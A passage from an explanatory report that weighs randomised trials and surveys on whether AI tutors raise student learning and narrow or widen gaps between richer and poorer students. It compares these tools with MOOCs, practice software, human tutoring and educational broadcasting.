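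A simple calculation supports him. If the assistant affected only the 15% who used it, their grades must have fallen by 0.29 / 0.15, or about 1.9 SD, to lower the average by 0.29 SD. That would take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 3rd, in many cases after a single session. No experiment with AI has found an effect close to this size. GPT Base in Turkey lowered exam scores by 0.19 SD, even though students used it heavily for practice.

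The assistant could also have affected students who never opened it. According to *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a post on a pseudonymous blog, grades fell among these students, perhaps because an official assistant made using AI for coursework seem acceptable and they turned to ChatGPT. This is possible, but students in the comparison classes had ChatGPT too, and the official assistant would have had to change non-users' habits enormously.

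Differences between instructors are a simpler explanation, since some grade more generously than others. Random assignment balances such differences on average, but with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict ones could lower the results noticeably. Having more students in each class does little to help, because they all share an instructor. If an instructor sets fewer online quizzes, students will also have less recorded participation, however hard they work. If quizzes and discussions count towards the grade, participating less could also lower grades without any loss of learning.

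Even if the loss is real, it is not clear evidence about AI tutors, because in most courses the assistant was a general chatbot with access to the course materials. It gave direct answers unless an instructor switched it to a tutoring mode, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

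### Nineteen universities: higher exam scores

Soon afterwards, a larger trial reported the opposite result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) invited instructors to design AI tools for their own classes. The trial ran for three semesters from spring 2025 and involved 55 classes with 7,200 students, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, data analysis and forecasting.

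Every instructor first had to submit a plan and say how they would measure learning. The researchers then grouped similar classes and randomly chose which would start using AI immediately and which would wait a term. The instructors built the tools, and most classes combined several kinds. Nineteen classes had coaching agents that questioned students about their reasoning, and 18 had tutors for practice and exam preparation. In others, students interviewed simulated clients or managers. Most instructors designed their tools so that students had to attempt a problem before getting the answer.

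Li and colleagues compared how much each class changed after getting AI with how much classes still waiting for it changed, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose a class usually averages 70 points and scores 75 in its first term with AI, while classes still waiting rise from 70 to 72. The estimated effect is 3 points, since 2 of the 5 points would probably have come anyway. This method removes the effect of any lasting difference between strict and generous instructors, which is the main worry about Maryland.

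The AI tools raised exam scores by 0.26 SD in a comparison of class averages and by 0.32 SD in a comparison of individual students. The first figure is safer because the class averages include everyone. For the individual comparison, students in classes with AI could refuse to share their scores, and about a fifth did so in the average class. If weaker students refused more often, the second figure would be too high.

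Li and colleagues counted only supervised exams, most of them on paper, so students could not have used AI to answer. But they added this rule after the trial had begun, and it removed ten classes' results from the analysis of learning. The reason for the rule is sound, but changing rules late gives researchers more freedom to reach a positive result, even if they don't intend to. Li and colleagues also left out two classes that had hardly used their planned tools, so the main estimate differs slightly from the effect of assignment alone. Analyses that kept those two classes gave similar results.

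### Why the two university trials disagree

The table sets out the main differences. The range for Maryland is a rough calculation from the reported significance level.

| | Maryland | 19 universities |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers randomised | 30 instructors | 55 classes |
| Tool | One assistant for all courses | Designed by each instructor |
| Main comparison | Other instructors' classes | Changes from each class's past results |
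| Outcome | Final grades | Supervised exams |
| Effect on all courses | −0.29 SD | +0.26 SD (class averages) |
| Plausible range | About −0.6 to just above zero | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| Students' use | 15% ever used it | Uneven, according to half the instructors |

Both estimates are imprecise, and an effect close to zero is near the edge of each range. The estimates differ by more than half a standard deviation. Chance is unlikely to explain all of that difference, but it could explain a good part of it.

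Li and colleagues think the main reason is who designed the tools, because instructors know where their own students get stuck, while a central office or research team has to guess. They contrast their trial with Maryland and with the Turkish experiment, where researchers provided the tools. The contrast is less clear than they suggest. Maryland's instructors could choose the assistant's materials and switch on its tutoring mode, though few did. In Turkey, GPT Tutor had a list of common mistakes from the school's own teachers, but students who used it still did no better on the exam than those with a textbook.

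The instructors may matter as much as their designs. Li and colleagues recruited instructors who were willing to plan an AI tool for their course, and gave them regular meetings, workshops and technical help. The instructors could also adjust the tools during the term. An instructor who has put that much work into a tool will probably mention it in class and build assignments around it. The Maryland instructors received guides and a weekly email about how much their students had used the assistant. If a university told all its staff to design an AI tool, the average result would probably fall below 0.26 SD, just as the effects of planning exercises shrank when researchers expanded them from a few MOOCs to hundreds.

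The instructors' enthusiasm could also have raised scores without any help from the AI. They knew when they were using their new tools, and may have taught with more energy that term or spent more class time on material that would be in the exam. Comparing a class with its past results cannot separate the effect of any such changes from the effect of the tool, because both would have begun at the same time. The trial therefore measures the effect of letting a motivated instructor redesign part of a course around AI, with plenty of support. That may be what a university wants to know, but it does not show whether students learn more when they have an AI tutor.

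The trials point to the same possible side effect, which is that students ask their instructors for less help. At Maryland, students who used the assistant were more likely than other students in the same classes to say that they asked their instructors fewer questions. About a quarter of the instructors interviewed by Li and colleagues noticed changes in how students sought human help, such as fewer emails and office visits. This saves everyone time if the missing questions were about deadlines, but if they were about ideas in the course, students may have got a quicker but worse explanation than their instructors would have given.

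The gain is more believable than the loss, because supervised exams measure learning better than grades do and because so few Maryland students used the assistant. Neither trial tested Li and colleagues' explanation directly. To do that, researchers would have to recruit instructors who were all willing to design their own tools, randomly give half of them a ready-made one instead, and offer both groups the same support.

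## Which students use AI for learning and which gain from it

AI tutors could narrow or widen the gap between richer and poorer students, depending on which students have AI, which of them use it, and how much each group learns from it. Surveys from 2025 cover access and use fairly well. The evidence on learning comes from trials, most of which had too few students to compare the groups.

### Who has AI and who uses it

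The largest survey is part of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs every few years. The 2025 round included 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies (OECD, 2026) and was the first to ask how often students used chatbots such as ChatGPT for schoolwork. The questionnaire listed four purposes: summarising a text, researching a new topic, drafting an assignment and "to help me learn". On average across OECD countries, only 14% of students never or almost never used chatbots for any of these, according to OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

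Students who used AI frequently tended to come from better-off families than those who didn't use it. The OECD's index of family background combines parents' education and jobs with possessions at home, so these results don't separate education from income. The OECD suggests that some students lack a device, a stable internet connection or a paid AI tool. But the 14% who didn't use AI include students who could use a chatbot and choose not to, so in these countries having no access at all can explain only a small part of the differences in use.

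Poorer students in the United States seem to rely more on chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers in the autumn of 2025, 54% said they had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* reports that 20% of teenagers in households with incomes below $30,000 a year did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The share was similar in households with incomes between $30,000 and $75,000, but only 7% in those with higher incomes. About six in ten Black and Hispanic teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, compared with roughly half of White teenagers. Pew gives no breakdown by parents' education or type of school.

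PISA and Pew can both be right, because they measured different things. A student who asks a chatbot one question every evening and does the rest of her homework alone counts as a frequent user in PISA, but would not be among Pew's heaviest users. The PISA pattern is also an average across many countries, so it may not hold in the United States.

### What students use it for

How often students use AI is a poor measure of whether they learn from it. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that, after adjusting for family background, students who never or almost never used AI to draft assignments scored 509 in PISA science, while those who used it this way almost every day scored 481. The OECD designed the PISA scale to have a standard deviation of about 100 points, so the difference is nearly 0.3 SD.

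This does not show that AI lowers scores. After the same adjustment, students who used AI weekly to help them learn scored about as well as those who never did, but students who used it twice a month or less scored lower. Such occasional use can hardly do much harm, so at least some of these differences must come from which students choose each pattern of use. Some students may also turn to AI because they are already struggling. Comparing countries does not settle the question either. Students in Japan and Estonia use AI for schoolwork less often than those in Korea and Singapore, and all four countries do well in science.

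PISA also provides some evidence on the worry that advantaged students will learn to use AI better. About six in ten students said their lessons had included judging the quality of information from AI, and disadvantaged students were less likely to say so. It is less clear whether these lessons help. Students who used AI often and had received such lessons scored slightly higher than other students. But across all students, the OECD found no average link between the lessons and science scores after adjusting for student and school background.

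### What self-reports miss

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI depend on who is asked. In Pew Research Center (2026), 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only about half of parents thought their teenager did. Teenagers may also leave out use that their school forbids, or forget the AI built into a search engine.

A bigger problem is that students who use AI in opposite ways can give the same answer. A student who asks a chatbot why her method failed and a student who copies its solution can both say they use it "to help me learn", and both have done their schoolwork with its help. Pew's income gap could therefore mean that poorer students get more explanations, do less of their own work, or both.

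Both surveys asked about chatbots in general, so they do not show which students use AI tutors. A survey about tutors would be a reasonable guide to uptake, but engagement matters more, and judging it requires a record of what students typed. In Tennessee, nearly every student could truthfully have said they had used Khanmigo, but few used it seriously.

### Who takes up optional help

The best evidence on who uses a free tutor comes from a service with human tutors. *The Inequity of Opt-in Educational Resources* (Robinson, Bisht and Loeb, 2025) studied a school system that gave students online tutoring on demand. Only 19% of students ever used it. The Hechinger Report's *Many schools are buying on-demand tutoring* adds that 12% of students who had got a D or an F in a class used it, and that students who were doing well were twice as likely to use it as those at risk of failing.

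The researchers then ran an experiment with 4,763 students to test whether messages would increase use. Messages to students alone had no effect. Messages to both parents and students raised use by 46%, but Robinson and colleagues still describe take-up as low. If the 46% applies to the share of students who ever logged in, that share would have risen from 19% to about 28%. Messaging parents also depends on their having time to read the message and act on it.

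Many students don't start tutoring even when someone identifies those who need help and contacts their parents. In Toronto, teachers picked out struggling students in grades 4 to 8, and researchers offered the parents of a randomly chosen group about an hour a week of online tutoring at home. *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning* (2026) reports that only 45% of the students offered tutoring attended a first session in the first year.

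In the Maryland trial, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that students with better high-school grades were generally less likely to use the university's AI assistant than those in the bottom quarter, and that Hispanic students were more likely to use it than White students. Some of the differences by grades were not statistically significant, and few students used the assistant at all. The assistant also usually gave direct answers, which may attract different students from a tutor who makes them work.

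Supervision can reduce these differences in use. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a field experiment in India in which in-school support and supervision raised practice on Khan Academy from 7 to 47 minutes a week. Mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks, and both weaker and stronger students gained. The experiment tested practice software, not an AI tutor, but supervision probably helps with both.

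### Results for different groups in the trials

The next table lists the subgroup results. Those for Sierra Leone, Taiwan, and Germany and the Netherlands come from the review by Walker and colleagues. The Taiwanese experiment gave all students the same AI tutor and compared two ways of ordering their exercises. The trial in Germany and the Netherlands gave some university students ChatGPT while they learned to program.

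| Trial | Students compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | First-generation and other students | Estimated loss in grades more than twice as large for first-generation students |
| Tennessee (Khanmigo) | Eligible and not eligible for free or cheaper school meals | Gains almost equal |
| England (Medly) | Disadvantaged and other students | Gains of 0.28 and 0.35 SD, a difference that could easily be chance |

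| Sierra Leone (Gemini) | By earlier attainment | Larger gains for stronger students |
| Taiwan | By experience and school | Larger gains for beginners and in lower-ranked schools |
| Germany and the Netherlands | By earlier knowledge | No average effect, but a wider gap between students who knew little and the rest |

Only the first three rows compare students by social background. The others mostly compare them by what they already knew, which is related to social background but not the same.

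The result for first-generation students, whose parents did not complete a degree, is the most alarming in the table and among the least reliable. Differences between strict and generous instructors probably explain much of the average loss. They could also explain the larger loss among first-generation students, for example if more of those students happened to have strict instructors.

In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low estimated that students eligible for free or cheaper meals gained 0.005 SD more per term than the others, with a plausible range from about −0.03 to +0.04. That range is wide relative to the average gain of 0.04 SD a term, so poorer students could have gained almost nothing, or about twice as much as the rest. The results by sex, ethnicity, special educational needs and earlier scores were equally inconclusive.

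The programme could still narrow the gap between participants and their classmates, because only students who were behind in mathematics received it. If participants gain 0.08 SD in a year and their classmates' scores are unaffected, the gap shrinks by 0.08 SD, even if every participant gains the same amount. That narrowing would come from the school's choice of whom to help, and any effective remedial programme could achieve it.

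Medly's trial compared the gains of students eligible for free school meals with those of other students. Harrison and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.57 marks, with a plausible range from more than two marks in favour of one group to more than three in favour of the other. The average gain was 2.56 marks, so the trial does not rule out that one group got nearly all of the benefit.

Larger studies of ordinary practice software may be a better guide to how much weak students gain. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames and colleagues, 2026), a study of Khan Academy, used three years of data on more than 200,000 students and found that weaker students gained less from each hour of practice. It was not a randomised trial, and the software did not include an AI tutor. A tutor that explains mistakes might help weaker students most, because they make more mistakes, but they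 may also find it harder to say what they don't understand.

### Why subgroup results are fragile

A trial that is large enough to measure an average effect is usually too small to compare groups. Suppose that researchers randomly assign individual students and estimate the average effect with a standard error of 0.05 SD. If half the students are poor, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Each half has half as many students, so the standard error of its effect is larger by a factor of √2, or about 0.07.
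2. The difference between the two effects contains the errors of both, so its standard error is √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.10.

The standard error has doubled. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of students, the trial would need four times as many students to detect a difference between groups that is as large as the average effect. To detect a difference half that size, it would need 16 times as many.

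The problem is worse when the groups are unequal in size. The plausible ranges from the Medly trial imply that it could reliably distinguish the two groups only if their gains differed by well over 0.36 SD, which is more than its average effect. The two groups' estimates are close together, but the one for disadvantaged students is less precise because there were fewer of them. Its range runs from −0.04 to 0.59 SD and so includes zero, while the range for the other students does not. This difference does not show that Medly works only for better-off students.

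Researchers also tend to make many comparisons. If a tutor has the same effect on everyone and researchers test ten independent ways of dividing up the students, the chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of students and found limited evidence of differences, apart from the larger losses in the first-generation group. That difference appears both in the full sample and in the comparison of sections of the same course, but the second sample is part of the first, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

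These problems affect reassuring results as much as alarming ones. A finding of no significant difference between rich and poor students in a trial of this size is weak evidence that a tutor is fair. Walker and colleagues conclude that the research leaves substantial uncertainty about whether AI reduces or reinforces inequality.

### The case that AI tutors narrow gaps

The hopeful argument is that if two students both use an AI tutor, the one with nobody else to ask should gain more than the one whose parents can explain algebra or pay for a human tutor.

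Evidence supports some steps of this argument. In the experiment by Northcutt and colleagues, an hour with an AI tutor was about as useful as an hour with a human tutor. The students who most need help at home are also getting less of it. In almost all countries with data, students reported less family support in PISA 2025 than in 2022, and the decline was especially common among disadvantaged students and boys. Pew's survey shows that poorer American teenagers are willing to use chatbots for schoolwork.

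There is little direct evidence for the central step, that an AI tutor adds less for students who already have help. None of the trials in the table compares students who had a tutor or help at home with students who did not. The larger gains for stronger students in Sierra Leone suggest that starting ahead can make AI more useful, although that trial does not show how much help the students had outside school.

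Recent test scores do not support the argument either. In PISA 2025, advantaged students scored 85 points higher in science than disadvantaged students. This gap had narrowed since 2022, while chatbots were spreading, but the OECD attributes the narrowing of socio-economic gaps over this period to falling scores among advantaged students, which does not benefit poorer students. PISA also cannot show whether AI contributed.

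### The case that they widen gaps

Sceptics argue that an AI tutor helps students who can direct their own learning. These students have to notice when they are confused, ask a useful question and keep going without an adult. Sceptics expect students whose families and schools have taught them these skills to use the tutor more and learn more from it. In MOOCs, too, teenagers with better-educated parents were more likely to enrol and to earn a certificate.

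Studies of on-demand tutoring provide good evidence that attainment is linked to the use of optional help, although Maryland's assistant is a partial exception. The evidence is mixed on whether stronger students learn more from the same amount of use. Results from Khan Academy practice and the Sierra Leone trial suggest that they do, the Taiwanese experiment suggests the opposite, and the Tennessee trial was inconclusive. Poorer students may also use chatbots to avoid work more often than richer students do. The Turkish experiment showed that unrestricted help can lower exam scores, and Pew found that poorer teenagers rely on chatbots more, but no survey here connects the two findings by showing what those teenagers ask for.

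One condition combines the two arguments. An optional tutor narrows the gap only if

(poorer students' rate of use / richer students' rate of use) × (poorer users' gain / richer users' gain) > 1.

If poorer students are half as likely as richer students to use the tutor, those who do must gain more than twice as much as richer users for the tutor to narrow the gap between the two groups. If a school gives everyone supervised time with it, both groups use it at nearly the same rate, and poorer students need to gain only slightly more. Unequal use is therefore the part of the problem that schools can do most about.

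The size of the average gain also limits how much the gap can change. Even if every poorer student and no richer student used a tutor that raised each user's scores by 0.10 SD, the gap would shrink by only 0.10 SD. That is about an eighth of the 85-point gap in PISA, which is roughly 0.85 SD.

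## Whether the MOOC record applies to AI tutors

At a Stanford University summit on AI and education, John Hennessy, a former Stanford president, asked a panel why this time was different from the "MOOC revolution." Susanna Loeb answered that earlier technology could not generate anything. Rebecca Winthrop, who wrote a book on disengaged teenagers, said that schools had invited MOOCs in, whereas AI just "showed up." Neerav Kingsland, of the AI company Anthropic, thought people should at least assume that such a powerful technology would have a big impact on education, whether good or bad.

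Dan Meyer, who writes a newsletter about education technology and was in the audience, replied in *Highlights from Stanford's AI+Education Summit* that much the same people had talked about MOOCs in much the same way ten years earlier. He expects AI tutors to fall short for the same reason MOOCs did, which is that "it's humans who help humans do hard things". He thinks such products put a "bell jar" around the student and the software, leaving everyone else outside.

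### The argument and its critics

Set out in full, the argument from MOOCs has four steps:

1. MOOCs gave huge numbers of people access to good teaching, but few of them went on to learn much from it.
2. The cause was that students lacked motivation and human support.
3. AI tutors leave that cause in place.
4. AI tutors will therefore disappoint in the same way.

The claim about access and learning is broadly right. Only about one registration in twenty led to a certificate, but students who stayed in MIT's physics MOOC did learn, and Georgia Tech's online degree enrolled people who would otherwise not have studied. If AI tutors had similar results, they would be useful to a well-prepared minority and fall far short of what the headlines promised. That would still count as a success by some standards. On the Stanford panel, Shantanu Sinha of Google rejected the claim that education technology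 had transformed nothing, and described a girl in Afghanistan who had continued her schooling with MOOC-style videos. Meyer found the story inspiring but objected that this was a much smaller transformation than people had promised.

Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente reach a similar forecast by looking at schools and universities instead of students. They argue that new technologies almost never disrupt education, because they are "domesticated by existing cultures and systems". Universities turned MOOCs into online master's degrees, a product they already sold. In 2019, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente named AI as a possible next case. Khanmigo's use in Tennessee fits their account, since schools added it to existing remedial sessions.

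Domestication is a prediction about how much schools will change, and a tool can raise scores without changing schools. It also rests on the assumption that institutions decide how a technology is introduced. Chatbots may be an exception, as Winthrop's remark suggests, because students began using them for homework before most schools had a policy on them. Schools that have to rethink homework and coursework as a result are adapting to chatbots at least as much as they are domesticating them.

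Stephen Downes, who co-taught the first MOOC in 2008, calls the comparison with MOOCs a trope. He argues that critics judge only the MOOCs that universities built from videos and quizzes. In his view, MOOCs were about people learning to teach themselves, and their effect has to be looked for outside institutions. He also says that only one "very foolish person" predicted the end of education as we know it. That understates what people said at the time, since Clayton Christensen expected half of American universities to go bankrupt, partly because of online learning.

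Downes is right that records from edX cannot show what people learned elsewhere. But he offers no measure of that learning, so his claim is hard to check. It also does little to support optimism about AI tutors in schools, because people who teach themselves are by definition motivated, and the argument from MOOCs is about people who are not.

### What held MOOC students back

In *The Human Factor* (2019), Baum and McPherson conclude that the central problem with fully online courses is too little personal interaction among students and between students and instructors. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente likewise write that advisers, tutors and groups of fellow students provide the most important support. They add that such support costs money, so online teaching that works for all kinds of students may cost about as much as teaching on campus.

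"Motivation and human support" covers at least two things, however. A student may need a person to explain the material, or she may need a timetable, a deadline and somebody who notices when she stops studying. The Russian trial suggests that prepared students can manage without a teacher in the room if they have a degree course, classmates and exams. The San Jose pilot suggests that badly prepared students need more structure than a few phone calls from mentors.

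An AI tutor will always be second best if students mainly need a person to teach them. But if they mainly need someone to organise their work, a school can do that and leave much of the explaining to the AI tutor.

The field experiment in India by Oreopoulos and colleagues is the best test of the second possibility. All 83 schools were government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh with access to Khan Academy. Some, chosen at random, also got a staff member whose only job was to make sure students used it. These staff kept the internet connection working, set up accounts, protected the weekly practice time, supervised sessions, matched the exercises to what teachers were covering and checked progress. With this support, students practised more than six times as much, and their mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation.

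Meyer is right that people made the difference, but they did so mostly by getting students to do the exercises, which were on a screen. His bell jar describes a poor way of using software, which a school can avoid.

### Four differences between AI tutors and MOOCs

Defenders of AI tutors point to several differences from MOOCs. A difference weakens the argument from the MOOC record only if it affects a step where MOOCs lost students, mostly uptake and engagement.

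**AI tutors respond to the student's own mistakes, which a recorded lecture cannot do.** This mainly affects how much students learn while they are working, but it could also affect whether they carry on. Some of the MOOC students who planned to finish but left early may have been stuck, and a tutor's help might have kept them in the course.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment that nearly isolates this difference. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, the Tennessee district that also tested Khanmigo, used a mathematics practice program called NUMI, and the researchers randomly gave some of them AI support as well. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a larger share of them correctly. Responding to mistakes therefore takes time away from new problems. The researchers stress that AI makes tutoring easier to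 expand only if students use it to reason through mistakes and not to avoid effort.

**Students already use chatbots without being asked.** According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet. Nearly half of the 15-year-olds in the PISA survey used chatbots for learning at least weekly. Uptake of MOOCs was different because students had to find a course and register for it.

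Students have mostly taken up general chatbots, which will solve the problem for them. Sinha told the Stanford audience about Google's LearnLM, which withholds the answer even when a student asks for it. Meyer reports that Winthrop doubted children would choose it over a version that gave them the answer. Some would, especially before a supervised exam. Still, an AI tutor has to compete with a free and easier alternative on the same device, and MOOCs never faced a competitor quite like that.

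**Schools can require students to use an AI tutor**, but nobody could make an adult finish a free online course. The Indian experiment shows that schools can enforce proper use of practice software, or at least that boarding schools with a staff member assigned to it can. Downes dismissed such enforcement as "not practical". In ordinary American schools, Oreopoulos and Low got students to practise for about 30 minutes a week, roughly what Khan Academy recommends, whereas typical voluntary use is often close to zero.

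Requiring use therefore addresses much of the uptake problem that made MOOCs fail, but it does less for engagement. In Tennessee, schools could require practice, but students still chose whether to ask the tutor for help, and most students didn't ask most of the time.

The most important objection to judging AI tutors by past technology is that AI models are getting better and cheaper very quickly, while a recorded lecture from 2012 is no better today.

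### What faster progress would change

Epoch AI, a research group, compared the prices of models that reached the same scores on six benchmarks. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the typical fall at a factor of about 13 a year, faster than for any other transformative technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a conversation that cost a dollar would cost less than a cent after three years.

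Published trials test old software. The Turkish experiment used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and the Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o. Results that depend on how often the AI makes mistakes go out of date fastest. For instance, geometry students at Hobart High School lost patience with Khanmigo partly because it made errors, and newer models make far fewer.

Lower prices for AI tutors matter less than they seem to. MOOCs were free, so something other than price stopped their students. Khan Academy with Khanmigo costs about $15 per student a year, so a school could save no more than that even if running the model cost nothing. Paying adults to supervise the sessions costs much more, and AI progress has not lowered that cost.

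Improving the model helps students only in proportion to how much they use the tutor. Suppose a student makes 100 mistakes in a term and asks the tutor about 17 of them, which is close to the typical rate in Tennessee. If half of those conversations clear up a misunderstanding, she clears up 8 or 9. A perfect tutor would raise that to 17, while the original tutor would raise it to 50 if she asked about every mistake.

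Progress in AI could still change the outcome if it made students more willing to engage. Oreopoulos and Low leave open whether students would use a tutor more if it spoke first, could see their work or remembered them from last week. These features depend on better and cheaper models, and no large trial has yet tested them all together in ordinary schools. Kingsland thinks the technology is "about there" but that nobody has "the product right". If so, the main thing missing is a better product rather than more capable models, and the MOOC record remains relevant until somebody shows that a new design gets ordinary students to do the work.

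### A risk that MOOCs did not carry

The comparison with MOOCs understates the risk that AI tutors will harm learning. Someone who dropped out of a MOOC lost a few hours but was otherwise no worse off. A chatbot, unlike a video lecture, can do a student's homework, and the students in Turkey who practised with one did worse in the exam than students who had only a textbook.

Setting up the AI to withhold answers may not remove the risk. At the Stanford summit, Guilherme Lichand presented an experiment on creative tasks in which middle-school students used an AI with safeguards against doing the work for them. They did better on some tasks while they had the AI and worse after it was taken away. Lichand said the loss was "four-fold" when they moved on to a different kind of task. The loss was concentrated among students who had come to think the AI was more creative than they were. Meyer's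 report of the talk has too little detail to judge the size of the effect, and creativity is harder to score than algebra. But the proposed cause is different from copying, so a rule against giving answers would not prevent it.

Rod Bristow, a former president of the education company Pearson, writes that learning is "done by you, not to you". In *Beyond Hype and Fluff*, he advocates education technology and thinks AI could widen access and save teachers time, but he warns that it will undermine learning if exams and coursework don't keep up. A forecast based on MOOCs alone would put the worst plausible effect on learning at about zero, but a forecast for AI has to allow for harm wherever students can get the work done for them.

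### Computer-assisted learning

AI tutors can also be compared with practice software used in schools, which is a closer match than MOOCs in several ways. It serves the same students in the same lessons, and researchers have run experiments on it for two decades. In mathematics, it usually raises scores by 0.05 to 0.20 SD. The effects are larger where it replaces especially weak teaching, which may be one reason the gain in India was so large. Reading software has done no better. A review summarised by Best Evidence (2021) found an average effect of 0.16 SD, or 0.11 SD for supplementary programs, which were most of what schools had bought, and the better studies found smaller effects.

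Companies often advertise larger gains. In Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*, Laurence Holt lists studies of four mathematics programs that found gains of 0.14 to 0.26 SD for "students who used the program as recommended". Khan Academy's figure was the highest, and it applied to the 4.7% of students who practised for at least 30 minutes a week. Holt compares such low usage to prescribing a drug to 100 patients and finding that 95 didn't take it properly.

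If the 4.7% of students who used the program heavily gained 0.26 SD because of it and nobody else gained anything, the average gain across all students would be 0.26 × 0.047, or about 0.01 SD. This estimate leaves out the small gains that students who practised less probably made, but it may also include gains that the heavy users would have made anyway.

Holt gives several reasons for low use, and they have different implications for AI tutors. One is that the students who most need the programs find them hard to understand. A researcher watched a seventh-grader click each answer in turn because she didn't know what "isolate the variable" meant, and the program had no way to tell her. An AI tutor could explain the phrase in seconds. Another program counted watching a video explanation as a hint and took points off for it, so students avoided the videos. A designer could fix that without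 AI. But a Harvard study of the program DreamBox found that use varied mainly with what teachers and schools did, and less with students' preferences. A better AI model would not change that by itself.

Holt also reports that the heaviest users of one program in Washington, DC, were more likely to be White or Asian and to live in richer areas. Other studies, including Khan Academy's, found no clear pattern, so practice software doesn't always favour the better-off.

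### Human tutoring, from two sigma to a sixth of one

Many people in the technology industry prefer to compare AI tutors with human ones. No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading* sets out their reasoning: Benjamin Bloom showed in 1984 that one-to-one tutoring is the best form of teaching, there will never be enough human tutors for everyone, and technology could fill the gap. Bloom's figure of two standard deviations, or "two sigma", makes the potential gain look very large.

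In *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, an article in Education Next, University of Texas professor Paul von Hippel traced the 2 SD figure to its source. Bloom's well-known graph was a hand-drawn illustration, and nearly all the evidence for it came from experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned children to ordinary lessons, to tutoring, or to "mastery learning", which adds quizzes, feedback and further quizzes to ordinary class lessons. After three weeks, the tutored children were about 2 SD ahead of those in ordinary lessons.

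Von Hippel admires the experiments but shows that tutoring was only part of what they tested. Unlike children in ordinary lessons, tutored children who scored below 80% or 90% on a quiz got corrections and a second quiz. The mastery-learning group, which had the extra quizzes but no tutor, gained 1.1 SD. That leaves 0.9 SD for the tutors, who had special training and replaced the normal lessons entirely. The final test covered only the unfamiliar topic the children had just studied. A 1982 analysis found that tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers, but by only 0.27 SD on broad standardised tests. The 0.9 SD from Bloom's students is therefore about what one would expect on a narrow test, given the results of other studies.

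Nobody has repeated the two-sigma result. None of the 96 tutoring trials in a 2020 analysis came near it, and the average effect was 0.37 standard deviations (SD). A handbook from AEFP, an association of researchers on education finance and policy, now gives an average of about 0.29 SD for a set of 96 trials. Von Hippel suggests that AI tutors should aim for about a third of an SD, and thinks that reaching it cheaply, on a broad test and for large numbers of students, would be "a huge triumph".

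Even a third of a standard deviation (SD) is more than large human tutoring programmes usually achieve. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined more than 260 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. In the trials most like what an American school district would run, with standardised tests and large numbers of students, the average was 0.21 SD for programmes that tutored 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those that tutored 1,000 or more. In Nashville, a programme for nearly 7,000 students produced modest gains in reading and none in mathematics, according to CommonWealth Beacon.

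Kraft and colleagues consider several explanations for the decline, and only some would apply to AI tutors:

- Larger programmes tend to offer fewer hours and put more students with each tutor. Software can give every student her own tutor at any size, although schools still have to find the hours.
- Programmes may start with the students who benefit most and then expand to others who benefit less. This would affect AI tutors just as much.
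- Schools carry out large programmes less carefully. Nothing about AI prevents this, and cancelled sessions in Tennessee are an example.
- Small programmes often serve students with similar scores, which makes a gain measured in standard deviations look larger, whoever does the tutoring.

An AI tutor should therefore lose less of its effect at scale than human tutoring does, but probably more than its developers expect. Kraft and colleagues also found that programmes kept more of their effect at scale when they combined several recommended features, such as frequent sessions and small groups. For an AI tutor, the equivalent would be time set aside for sessions and an adult in charge.

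### Radio, television and *Sesame Street*

People made similar promises about broadcasting long before MOOCs. In 1932, as Hansen and Reich recall, the founder of the Ohio School of the Air wrote that radio would "make universally available the services of the finest teachers". In 1961, a Ford Foundation report expected television to give poor students better teaching than they would otherwise get. Hansen and Reich conclude that none of radio, television, film, personal computers or the internet closed the gap between rich and poor students.

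*Sesame Street* is the main exception to this gloomy list. It began in 1969 as a programme for preschool children and aimed to help disadvantaged ones catch up. Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, call it the first MOOC because it delivered lessons electronically to millions of people at very low cost.

In the first experiment on the programme, researchers encouraged a random group of families to watch, but so many of the other families watched too that the researchers had no useful comparison group. In the second year, they chose places where poor families couldn't receive the programme, and gave a random group cable television or a converter for their set. Children in this group gained 0.36 SD more on a vocabulary test than the others. The researchers had also encouraged this group to watch, and critics pointed out that the encouragement itself might have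 made parents take more interest in learning.

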